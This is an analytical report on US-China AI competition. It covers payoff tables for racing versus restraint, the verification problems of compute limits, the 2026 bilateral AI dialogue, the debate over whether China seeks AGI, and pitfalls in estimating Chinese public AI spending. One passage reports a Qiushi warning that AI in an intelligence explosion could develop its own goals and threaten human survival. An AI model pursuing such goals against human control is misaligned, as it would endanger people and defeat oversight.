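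Both sides of the debate can use this formula. A bigger lead makes the leader safer, as Aschenbrenner argued, but halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead and does not require anyone to pull ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a follower that knows it is close behind has a reason to gamble.

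### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that two governments can each either race to superintelligence or proceed carefully, and give the outcomes invented values: 100 for reaching it first and safely, 20 if the rival does so, and 0 for a disaster. If both are careful, each has an even chance of being first and there is no risk of disaster, so each expects 60. If only one races, it is certain to be first, but the chance of disaster is 20 percent, so it expects 80 and its rival expects 16. If both race, each again has an even chance of being first, but the chance of disaster is 40 percent, so each expects 36.

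| US payoff, then China's | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 60, 60 | 16, 80 |
| **US races** | 80, 16 | 36, 36 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. If China is careful, the United States gets a payoff of 80 by racing and 60 by being careful. If China races, the United States gets 36 by racing and 16 by being careful. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 36 each, when they could have had 60 each by being careful.

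Different assumptions produce a different game. The next table gives one country's payoffs when some of the numbers change.

| What changes | Both careful | Racing alone | Careful alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 80 | 16 | 36 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Disaster is likelier: 50% if one races, 70% if both do | 60 | 50 | 10 | 18 | Do the same as the rival |
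| Losing is tolerable (worth 70) | 85 | 80 | 56 | 51 | Be careful, whatever the rival does |
| Racing adds no risk of disaster | 60 | 100 | 20 | 60 | Race, at no cost to safety |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, each government would choose to be careful if it trusted the other to do the same. In the third, there is no problem to solve. Much of the argument about racing is a disagreement, usually unstated, about which row describes the world.

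Rendall and colleagues ask whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, citing *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND paper by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon. The answer determines the value of losing in the table. If a lead brings only better products and somewhat better weapons, losing is tolerable and racing makes little sense. If it brings permanent domination, the value of losing falls towards zero. In the second row, a country that valued losing at zero would do at least as well by racing whatever its rival did, even at a 50 percent risk of disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, who fear that officials would reason this way, as some did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red".

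The table also assumes that the two countries are evenly matched. Suppose the United States would be first 80 percent of the time if both made the same choice. With the original risks, it would then expect 84 from mutual care and only 80 from racing alone, so it would hold back if it could be sure that China would too. China would expect 36 from mutual care and 80 from racing alone. The country that is behind therefore has more reason to cheat, as long as racing could put it ahead. A shortage of chips would give China less reason to cheat by making it harder to take the lead.

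### What restraint alone would cost

Supporters of the race reply that one-sided restraint gives the rival the lead. In the first table, the careful country gets 16 when its rival races, the worst possible result. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that the labs' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported.

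This is a good reply to proposals for a long American pause with no Chinese promise in return, because the American lead is too short to last through one. But it doesn't count against safety measures that take no time, and it assumes that China would race whatever the United States did.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country could begin one kind of restraint alone, by researching how to keep AI under control and sharing the results. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, no government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing has a drawback, though, because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful commercially, and possibly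 as a weapon.

### What each side could check

Proposals for joint limits go much further. Rendall and colleagues list calls for international restrictions on superintelligence, a worldwide halt to frontier development, and an international agency to regulate the technology. Others would move the most advanced research into one international project, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. That plan failed, and an agreement on AI would face some of the same obstacles. Each government would have to believe that its rival was complying, and accept enough monitoring to prove its own compliance.

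Large data centres are hard to hide. With cooling, 100,000 AI chips draw well over 100 megawatts, so they need big buildings and heavy power connections that satellites can see. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder, because the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions, and the two look similar from outside. Inspectors would need to enter the building, read its records or attach monitoring devices to the chips, and companies would fear that this could expose their secrets.

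Other promises are harder still to check. Even if two governments agreed to test every model before its release and let each other watch the tests, a company could avoid them by keeping its best model for internal use. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons is even harder to check, since an army could break it by changing the software on the first day of a war.

The faster a country could win by cheating, the better the monitoring has to be. If a decisive advantage requires a two-year lead, inspectors who find a secret project after three months leave the other side plenty of time to respond. But almost no inspections would be good enough if a lead of a few weeks were decisive.

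Better algorithms would also weaken any limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given level of capability fell by two-thirds every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years, few enough to hide in an ordinary commercial data centre. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit on compute could still delay superintelligence by several years if the two governments kept lowering it.

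They have more hope for joint research on safety, which might succeed even if everything else failed. Such research needs little verification, because a country that hides its failures mostly harms itself. They would begin by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have not tried any of these limits, and in 2025 they announced no talks on AI risk. However, Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes an informal network in which American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers at think tanks and universities.

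Official talks resumed after a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where the two countries agreed to a new round on AI safety. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, some former American officials supported the talks out of national self-interest, saying they would teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The negotiators proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, name mistrust and American accusations of AI theft as obstacles.

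Later that week Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, where he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The two leaders signed no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but their governments announced regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, though the American one calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

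On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to go further and share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. A week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

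Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to involve humans in every military decision that AI makes, and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports Xi saying more generally that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

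Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and he is probably right. An incident channel and a promise about weapons do not slow either country's AI developers, which is partly why the two governments could agree to them so quickly. If the two governments are in the second row of the table, where each would be careful if it trusted the other, regular talks could do a lot of good. In a true prisoner's dilemma, they would also need inspections and some penalty for cheating.

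It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Trump told Fox News that he expects to see Xi in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year, and AsiaOne expects tariffs to be the main unresolved issue. The two presidents could also settle who answers the incident channel and which incidents each side would have to report.

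## The case that China is pursuing different aims

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. According to Chan (2026), they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services. A government with that aim could accept an American company reaching AGI first, as long as Chinese companies could copy the result soon afterwards. It would have little reason to take risks for the sake of speed.

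### Several races at once

Chan does think China is competing hard. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes contests in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

Efficiency means getting more out of scarce compute. Many Chinese models use mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only some of the model's parameters. Chinese developers also use quantization, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 500 at four bits.

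Chinese developers give models away to win users, then charge for related services such as support. The competition to put AI into physical products covers cars, phones, drones and robots. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying out humanoids on their assembly lines.

Chan attributes this pattern partly to government policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. The two causes are hard to separate, because a developer that badly wanted AGI but had few chips would also work on efficiency. Competition on efficiency is therefore weak evidence of a developer's aims. Work on robots and free models is better evidence, because a country that cared only about AGI would use the same engineers and chips for larger training runs.

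In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), an essay from February, Chan suggests three reasons why Chinese leaders might think differently from American ones:

- They are less sure that adding compute to today's methods will lead to AGI, or that it will come soon.
- They do not expect the first country to keep its advantage. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued at a conference in Beijing that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical method once someone has shown that it works, as they did with electric vehicles.
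- They see AI as something like electricity or the internet. China had an "Internet Plus" policy in 2015, and nobody "won" the internet.

The second reason matters most for the race debate because it contradicts the American claim that a small lead could become decisive. Chinese leaders could be wrong about this, or they could change their minds.

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, treats the two strategies as bets on when AI will bring economic returns. American investors are betting that frontier models will soon transform productivity. China is investing more narrowly, expecting models built for particular industries to bring benefits sooner and cheap models to win customers in developing countries. American share prices could collapse if AGI arrives later than expected, and China could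 waste money if its chosen industries grow slowly or its companies lack the computer systems to use AI well.

### What the official texts commit China to

AI Plus is the main adoption policy. The State Council issued it in August 2025 as an "opinion", a form of guidance that ministries and provinces turn into their own plans. It covers science, industry, consumption, public services, governance and international cooperation. The State Council wants the adoption rate of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Depending on how officials measure it, adoption might include owning a phone with a built-in assistant. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the 2030 goal more broadly, as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy. The 2035 goal, a fully "intelligent" economy and society, is too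 vague to test.

Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in AI Plus. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, makes the fullest argument against Chan's position in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, and uses AI Plus as central evidence. It cites the policy's support for large scientific models, companies built around AI, and agents throughout the economy. These plans require capable models, but an agent that processes tax forms is far from AGI, and Jamestown itself calls such capabilities "AGI-adjacent".

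China's government released its 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030, in March 2026. The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments. The government promises more computing clusters, government purchases of computing services, cheaper compute for small companies, and support for robots. It also wants to explore building "ultra-large" clusters, which could serve either widespread use or a frontier training run.

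Planners mention AGI in one phrase of the plan, encouraging the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". Johanna Costigan, one of the DigiChina commentators, takes this to mean that AGI is a worthwhile aim for researchers but not an urgent one. She notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 leaves it out. Her reading fits the rest of the plan, in which planners call for "extraordinary measures" to escape American chip controls but use no language that strong for AGI.

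However, Martin Chorzempa, another of the commentators, found military metaphors and talk of "fierce international competition" in the plan, and he sees striking similarities to the US AI Action Plan. But Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, calls the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers are doing so well.

Translation makes all these texts harder to interpret. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that does many tasks instead of one. The term appeared in the official summary of a 2023 Politburo meeting, and a People's Daily article later explained it by contrasting it with specialised AI. Chan concludes that officials mean something more modest by it than American developers mean by AGI. However, the passage he quotes also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes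 it as generalising like a human and solving new problems creatively. That is close to the American idea, so mistranslation can explain only part of the difference.

**Xi Jinping's statements** show that he wants China to lead in AI, but he does not say in them that it must reach AGI. In 2018 he urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers". In April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI, and called for advances in basic theory as well as hardware and software that China controls. Jamestown treats both speeches as steps towards an AGI strategy, though it accepts that Xi did not use the term in 2018. Chan notes that he did not mention AGI in 2025 either.

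At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi encouraged open-source AI and its use in industry, and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). The official summary does not mention AGI. But Xi also asked how people can get along with "thinking machines", according to Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), so he is at least considering more than AI's industrial uses. His practical promises were to help other countries develop AI, promote China's open-source models and train thousands of people, according to Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*.

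These promises fit the argument in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) that the dominant AI power may be the one whose systems are used in the most countries, even if its models are not the most powerful. A country with that aim is still seeking dominance, and the aim conflicts directly with the American goal of making US technology the world's default.

### The evidence for a drive towards AGI

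The strongest evidence against Chan comes from Chinese AI companies, and he presents much of it himself. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin said he named Moonshot after his ambition to reach AGI. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and described the next stage as superintelligence that improves itself. They mean roughly what American executives mean by these terms.

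Their plans have also become more specific. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. China could therefore enter a race without its leaders deciding to, much as the American race began among companies before Washington got involved. The government's main influence would then be over what these companies were allowed to do and how many chips they could get.

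Public bodies fund AGI research too, and Jamestown is right that their support goes well beyond a passing mention in a national plan. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which works on agents with human-like cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", and Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI. Shanghai followed with its own AGI programme in April 2025.

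But local officials have reasons to put a fashionable name on ordinary projects. Chan finds that their AGI policies offer the same support for compute, data and applications as their other AI policies. One of Jamestown's examples, a general AI competition in Inner Mongolia, does not look like a serious attempt to overtake OpenAI. It drew 120 companies and came with a centre for linking general AI to industry.

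Jamestown has a better argument, that adoption and AGI are parts of one strategy. Factories and robots produce data about the physical world, and paying customers fund research. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, describes how exposing AI to real-world problems in the city supports progress towards general AI. If that is true, a country could move towards AGI while appearing to care only about applications. But this route would be slow and would look very different from the crash programme that American advocates of racing fear.

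Chinese experts also discuss superintelligence openly, mostly as a danger. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues for caution in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview subtitled "Better slow than sorry". In June, Fudan University published a report on ethics in an age of artificial superintelligence, or ASI (Yang, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, 2026).

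Chinese officials seemed more interested in dangers other than human extinction. In September China dismissed a wave of American warnings about extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). That month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could be a weapon of "cognitive warfare" and threaten the political system.

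Two months later the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Even so, it weakens Chan's first reason, that Chinese leaders doubt whether such AI is near. The article is compatible with wanting either to prevent an intelligence explosion or to be the first to control it.

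Diplomatic statements about "super intelligence" are much weaker evidence, since President Trump chose the term. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the switch and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

Military interest gives China another reason to want the best models. Chan told the House committee that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. They can worry about falling behind without believing in AGI. In July 2026 Chinese officials were deeply worried that the United States would use Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work, to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360,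 has said China needs a Mythos of its own. Fear of particular American models could push China towards the frontier step by step, even if no Chinese leader decided to race for AGI.

### Why public documents may mislead

Chinese leaders write these texts for particular audiences. They use five-year plans to tell officials, banks and companies where to put their effort, and Xi's speech in Shanghai was partly an appeal to governments that might buy or use Chinese AI. Leaders would not announce a secret programme in either. They may also keep the wording vague so they can change course without contradicting themselves.

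The documents' age is also a problem. The State Council issued AI Plus in August 2025, and planners finished the five-year plan by March 2026. AI has improved a great deal since then, and documents written before Mythos cannot show how officials reacted to it.

Chan responds to the suspicion of secrecy by pointing out that Chinese officials and executives talk about AGI in public. If the government wanted to hide its interest, he argues, it would probably have told the executives to stop. This is a good argument that the whole subject isn't secret, but there could still be a classified military project alongside the public work. His other, stronger argument is that a real sprint would require the government to handle chips, data centres and models differently, and outsiders could see much of that.

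### Whether China leads in adoption

China's focus on AI adoption does not mean that it leads in adoption. CSIS compares three sources and finds that they conflict. The software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes asked organisations whether they used generative AI. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed people about their own use, and Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated the share of working-age people who use AI.

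| Source and date | What it measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use overall | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Regular use for work | 25% | 15% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use for both work and personal purposes | 31% | 42% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

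China's large lead in the first row depends on what "using" means. An organisation can answer yes after one department tries a chatbot. In the same survey, American organisations were slightly ahead in "fully implementing" AI.

In McKinsey's survey, the last two rows add up to the first (25 and 31 make 56 for China, and 15 and 42 make 57 for the United States and Canada). The 25 percent are therefore probably people who use AI only for work. If so, the survey shows a tie in use at work, and China appears to lead only because more of the Americans and Canadians also use AI at home.

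Microsoft's figures show a clear US lead in the share of people using AI. Microsoft bases them on data from its own software, adjusted for its share of each market. That adjustment is difficult in China, where many people use Alibaba's Qwen or ByteDance's Doubao, so Microsoft may be missing some Chinese users. Even so, CSIS calculates from these percentages that China has about 150 million users and the United States 58 million. Total users matter to a company that wants customers and data, but the share of people using AI is a better measure of how far it has changed an economy.

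China had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024, more than five times as many as the United States, which had 393,700. Many industrial robots only repeat programmed movements, so this number measures automation better than it measures AI. Driverless taxis are a closer test of AI use. According to DigiChina, they have spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while American companies had permission for commercial service in only six.

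DigiChina, citing a Chinese state-backed think tank, reports that cloud use is about 28 percent among Chinese organisations and roughly 60 percent in the United States. Companies that keep their own small server rooms find it harder to run large models and share scarce chips. Chinese planners want to move them to public clouds, which suggests that the government promotes adoption partly because Chinese companies have been slow.

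Adoption abroad further complicates the comparison, because an American company's use of AI can also be a Chinese developer's success. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer-service agent largely on Qwen. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, which is good evidence for Osaji's kind of race. At home, China probably has more AI users than the United States and certainly has more robots, but nobody has shown that its companies use AI more. All three sources date from before AI Plus could have had much effect.

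### Signs that Beijing had begun to race

In February 2026, Chan proposed three indicators that a government is sprinting for AGI. It would import as many advanced chips as it could, gather compute from private companies into one system, and make developers keep their best models closed.

When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within two years would be unlikely to turn away good chips to protect an industry that might need a decade to catch up. But low imports have been weaker evidence of China's aims since the United States tightened its export controls in November.

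The second indicator had not changed much by March. Officials are building a national computing network, but it is meant to increase the use of underused data centres across the country, and Chan saw no sign that officials were taking over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres. An ultra-large cluster reserved for one developer would suggest a change.

The third indicator has begun to change. In June and July 2026, the commerce ministry discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, The Straits Times reported. The talks covered both open and closed models, and officials considered treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly in the same period, so open releases had not yet stopped. Fear of theft or cyberattacks could also explain the restrictions, so closing models would be convincing evidence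 of a race only if the other two indicators also changed.

China has mobilised nationally to make its own chips, an effort Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like". The government supports the toolmakers, Huawei coordinates a network of factories and suppliers, and manufacturers accept low yields and high costs to avoid depending on foreign equipment. The equivalent for AGI would be a single project with priority access to money, researchers and chips. State investment does not yet look like that. The national AI fund holds less than 1 percent of DeepSeek, and dozens of developers still compete for the same hardware.

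Concentrating chips would be particularly hard to hide. Huawei expected to make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to deliver 500,000. A project that took 300,000 of these chips would use about a quarter of the two companies' combined supply. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would soon be short of compute and would have to explain the shortage to their customers.

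## Why China's public AI spending is hard to count

Money is easier to hide or exaggerate than AI chips. In July 2018 a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, put total spending on AI systems in China at $12 billion for 2017 and expected at least $70 billion by 2020. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) points out that she did not say whether these figures covered only government money or only research, and that her method was not public. A year later, a commentary in The Hill still compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

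Mistakes like these inflate estimates of Chinese public spending, but several other obstacles lower them, so an analyst who corrects only for exaggeration will probably underestimate the total.

### Research budgets with no line for AI

China's finance ministry sorts its research spending by stage, such as basic or applied research, and not by technology. Its accounts for 2018 show 436.7 billion yuan of R&D but no figure for AI. Analysts have to estimate AI's share, and each percentage point changes their estimate by about 4.4 billion yuan ($630 million).

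Estimates of AI's share of Chinese government R&D spending can be too high or too low, but the usual method probably pushes them up. Analysts take the share from programmes that publish their projects and that they already know fund AI research. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) warns against extending such shares to the whole budget. Of the funding channels it studied, only the National Key R&D Programs, which pay for research on set practical problems, and the National Natural Science Foundation had enough public data to analyse in full. Together these made up about 10 percent of the government's non-defence R&D. The finance ministry also left 308.8 billion yuan of science and technology spending unexplained in 2018. Some of it was probably military, and leaving it out makes an estimate too low.

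Even with a full list of projects, researchers have to decide which ones are about AI. Colvin and colleagues searched the Key R&D Programs for words related to AI and found 61 projects. After reading the descriptions, they judged that only 11 were mainly about AI, worth 162 million yuan. Another 33, worth 610 million yuan, were mainly about other subjects, such as data management, networks, robots or health software. Counting both groups as AI would have made the total almost five times as large.

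Their strict rule undercounts instead, because it leaves out any AI research inside a robotics or health project. They took the rule from the US government, whose own figures suggest how much it misses. The federal budget request for 2020 had $654 million for civilian projects mainly about AI and another $319 million for AI research inside other categories, so a strict count left out about a third of the American total.

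Research money also gets mixed up with purchases. Acharya and Arnold give the example of an AI-enabled surveillance system, whose budget may cover cameras, communications equipment and contractors as well as research. Government documents rarely separate these, so counting the whole system as R&D overstates research spending. Grants to companies can have the same effect. Companies received 21.5 percent of the projects in the Key R&D Programs, and if one of them used the money to adapt an existing product for a customer, US statisticians would not count that as research. But R&D is too narrow a measure of total state spending on AI, since it leaves out most data centres.

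Salaries create a smaller bias in comparisons of research grants. A grant from the US National Science Foundation can pay a senior researcher for up to two months, while its Chinese counterpart does not pay senior researchers' salaries. Their universities pay them instead, so a count of grants understates the cost of the Chinese research.

### Local money

Colvin and colleagues say that local governments may spend more on AI research than the central government does, because they carry out much of national policy. If so, an estimate that covers only the central government misses more than half the total.

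But the local money is hard to add up. Tianhe, a district of Guangzhou, has a pool of more than 300 million yuan a year for companies that make intelligent robots, according to the district government's *New policies fuel embodied intelligence robot industry with 300+ million yuan* (2026). China has more than 2,000 governments at this level, and those that support AI set their own terms. Luong quotes a Chinese market research firm that found many regions setting up AI funds "even though there are few local companies in the AI field".

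Many local documents give spending limits rather than actual spending. A draft policy for Zhongguancun Science City, a technology district in Beijing, allows up to 50 million yuan a year in rewards for suppliers of training data, up to 100 million for shared technical platforms, and up to 100 million for testing AI in industry. These limits add up to 250 million yuan, which could be mistaken for money the district has already spent.

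Money labelled as AI support can also go to projects that don't use AI. In July 2026 Shanghai offered up to 20 million yuan per project to bring AI into manufacturing, according to the municipal government's *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026). Industry-specific models and AI agents qualify, but so do industrial software and the industrial internet, which need not involve AI.

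Central and local figures can also overlap. Local governments help sponsor some Key R&D Programs, but the award notices do not name the sponsors, so an analyst could count a city's contribution twice, once as part of a central award and again in the city's own budget.

### Long promises and layers of funds

Officials usually announce an investment fund with one large total for its whole life. In March 2025 the head of China's planning agency said that a new state fund, the national venture capital guidance fund, would bring in $138 billion, as Nover reported in *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. The state gave the fund 100 billion yuan, about a tenth of that total, which also includes money that officials hope to attract from local governments and private firms over 20 years. The total averages about $7 billion a year, and AI is only one of the technologies the fund supports.

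Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more careful to state time periods. In a remark that CSET quotes, he compared a Shanghai programme of "$15 billion over 10 years" with $2 billion over five years at DARPA. Shanghai's planned total is seven and a half times DARPA's, but less than four times as large per year. Allen concluded that a Chinese local government might outspend the US federal government, but he was comparing an announced plan with the budget of one federal agency.

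City funds are layered too, like the Big Fund and the national AI fund beneath it. In January 2026 three state-run funds in Shanghai selected 17 smaller funds to invest in, six of them for AI. The three planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan of the smaller funds' combined 22.89 billion, according to the Shanghai municipal government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Adding the two figures to get 27.6 billion yuan would count the city's money twice. Even 22.89 billion overstates public spending if any of the other investors are private.

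Analysts could make the same mistake on a larger scale with the national venture capital fund. Its three regional funds are worth more than 50 billion yuan each, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). Adding the national fund to these would give more than 250 billion yuan but count some of the money twice.

### Tianjin's $15 billion

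In May 2018 the northern port city of Tianjin announced plans for AI funds worth 100 billion yuan ($15.7 billion), according to China Daily's *Tianjin to set up 100 billion yuan AI funds*. An American article the next year compared this with US government spending on AI research, which looked small by comparison. *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019) gives four reasons for its argument that the two figures measure different things.

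The Tianjin figure was the target for the whole fund, not an annual amount, and most Chinese guidance funds plan to spend their capital over periods of up to ten years.

The money was not R&D spending either, because a company can spend a guidance fund's investment on marketing or cleaners as well as research. Much of it was not for AI in the narrow sense. The city set aside 30 billion yuan for smart devices and for modernising traditional industries, and Colvin and colleagues found that the fund seemed to focus mostly on robotics.

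The US figure covered only federal money, and the Tianjin money did not come from China's central government. A fair comparison would have left Tianjin out or included spending by American states and cities.

Finally, the city had not spent the 100 billion yuan. It hoped to raise the money from financial institutions in China and abroad and from private companies, according to Chayora's *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*. The city promised to finance only a separate fund of 10 billion yuan for smart manufacturing. By September, *Traditional industrial center boosts its intelligent manufacturing* (Yang, 2018) described the larger fund as "up to" 100 billion yuan.

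A year earlier, Tianjin had similarly launched the Haihe Industry Fund with a headline figure of up to 500 billion yuan, of which the city itself had put in 20 billion, or 4 percent, according to Caixin Global's *Tianjin Jumps On Industry-Fund Bandwagon* (2017). Banks and other institutions had promised another 100 billion over five years.

A rough estimate of how far the AI fund's headline figure could shrink rests on two assumptions. The first is that the city would supply 25 percent of the money, a typical share for a guidance fund. The second is that the fund would raise a third of its target, the most that Chinese guidance funds as a whole had managed by late 2018, according to Acharya and Arnold.

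| Step | What is left |
|---|---|
| Announced total | 100 billion yuan |
| The city's share only (25%) | 25 billion yuan |
| Spread over ten years | 2.5 billion yuan a year |
| Without the 30% for smart devices and traditional industries | 1.75 billion yuan a year |
| If the fund raises a third of its target | 0.58 billion yuan a year |

The result is about $90 million a year, less than 1 percent of the headline figure, and it still would not be R&D spending. If the city supplied only 4 percent, as in the Haihe fund, the result would be about $15 million.

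It is unclear how much the Tianjin fund eventually raised, or whether it invested at all. In June 2020 an official said that the city's annual AI congresses had produced 200 cooperation agreements worth 261 billion yuan between 2017 and 2019, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *Tianjin makes great efforts in developing AI industry* (2020), but these agreements are also promises. In 2026 Tianjin's Nankai district set up a far smaller AI fund of 1 billion yuan with money from a state-owned investment company, according to taibo.cn's *Tianjin Nankai District Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Innovation Industry Fund established* (2026).

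### State companies and hidden support

State-owned enterprises can bias an estimate in either direction. A subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Technology owns 36 percent of Hikvision, a maker of facial-recognition systems, according to Luong. If Hikvision spent 1 billion yuan of its revenue on AI research, an analyst could count none of it, 360 million yuan or all of it as public spending.

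Colvin and colleagues treat state enterprises as ordinary businesses. Counting any of their spending as public would need a separate justification for each company, and probably for each purchase. Treating them as ordinary businesses is sensible for a comparison with US federal spending, but it produces too low a figure if officials told a company to invest. Public research can also take place inside private firms. By July 2022, companies such as iFlytek and Huawei managed nearly 40 percent of the 469 known state key laboratories.

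Other support is missing from most estimates because nobody records it as AI spending. Several local governments issue compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented computing power. According to MERICS, they typically cover 10 to 30 percent of a purchase, up to a yearly limit of 1 million to 10 million yuan per organisation. Some are open to companies that have nothing to do with AI, so even a published total for vouchers would not measure AI spending alone.

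A draft policy for Beijing's sub-centre, a district in the east of the city, is less generous. It would pay up to 30 percent of a contract, but no more than 500,000 yuan per company each year. A company would reach that limit with a bill of about 1.7 million yuan. The subsidy could help a start-up adapting an existing model but would make almost no difference to a company training a frontier model.

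The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization offers 100 million yuan in vouchers for buying training data, which cover up to 30 percent of a contract. The 100 million yuan is a ceiling on spending, since an unused voucher costs the city nothing.

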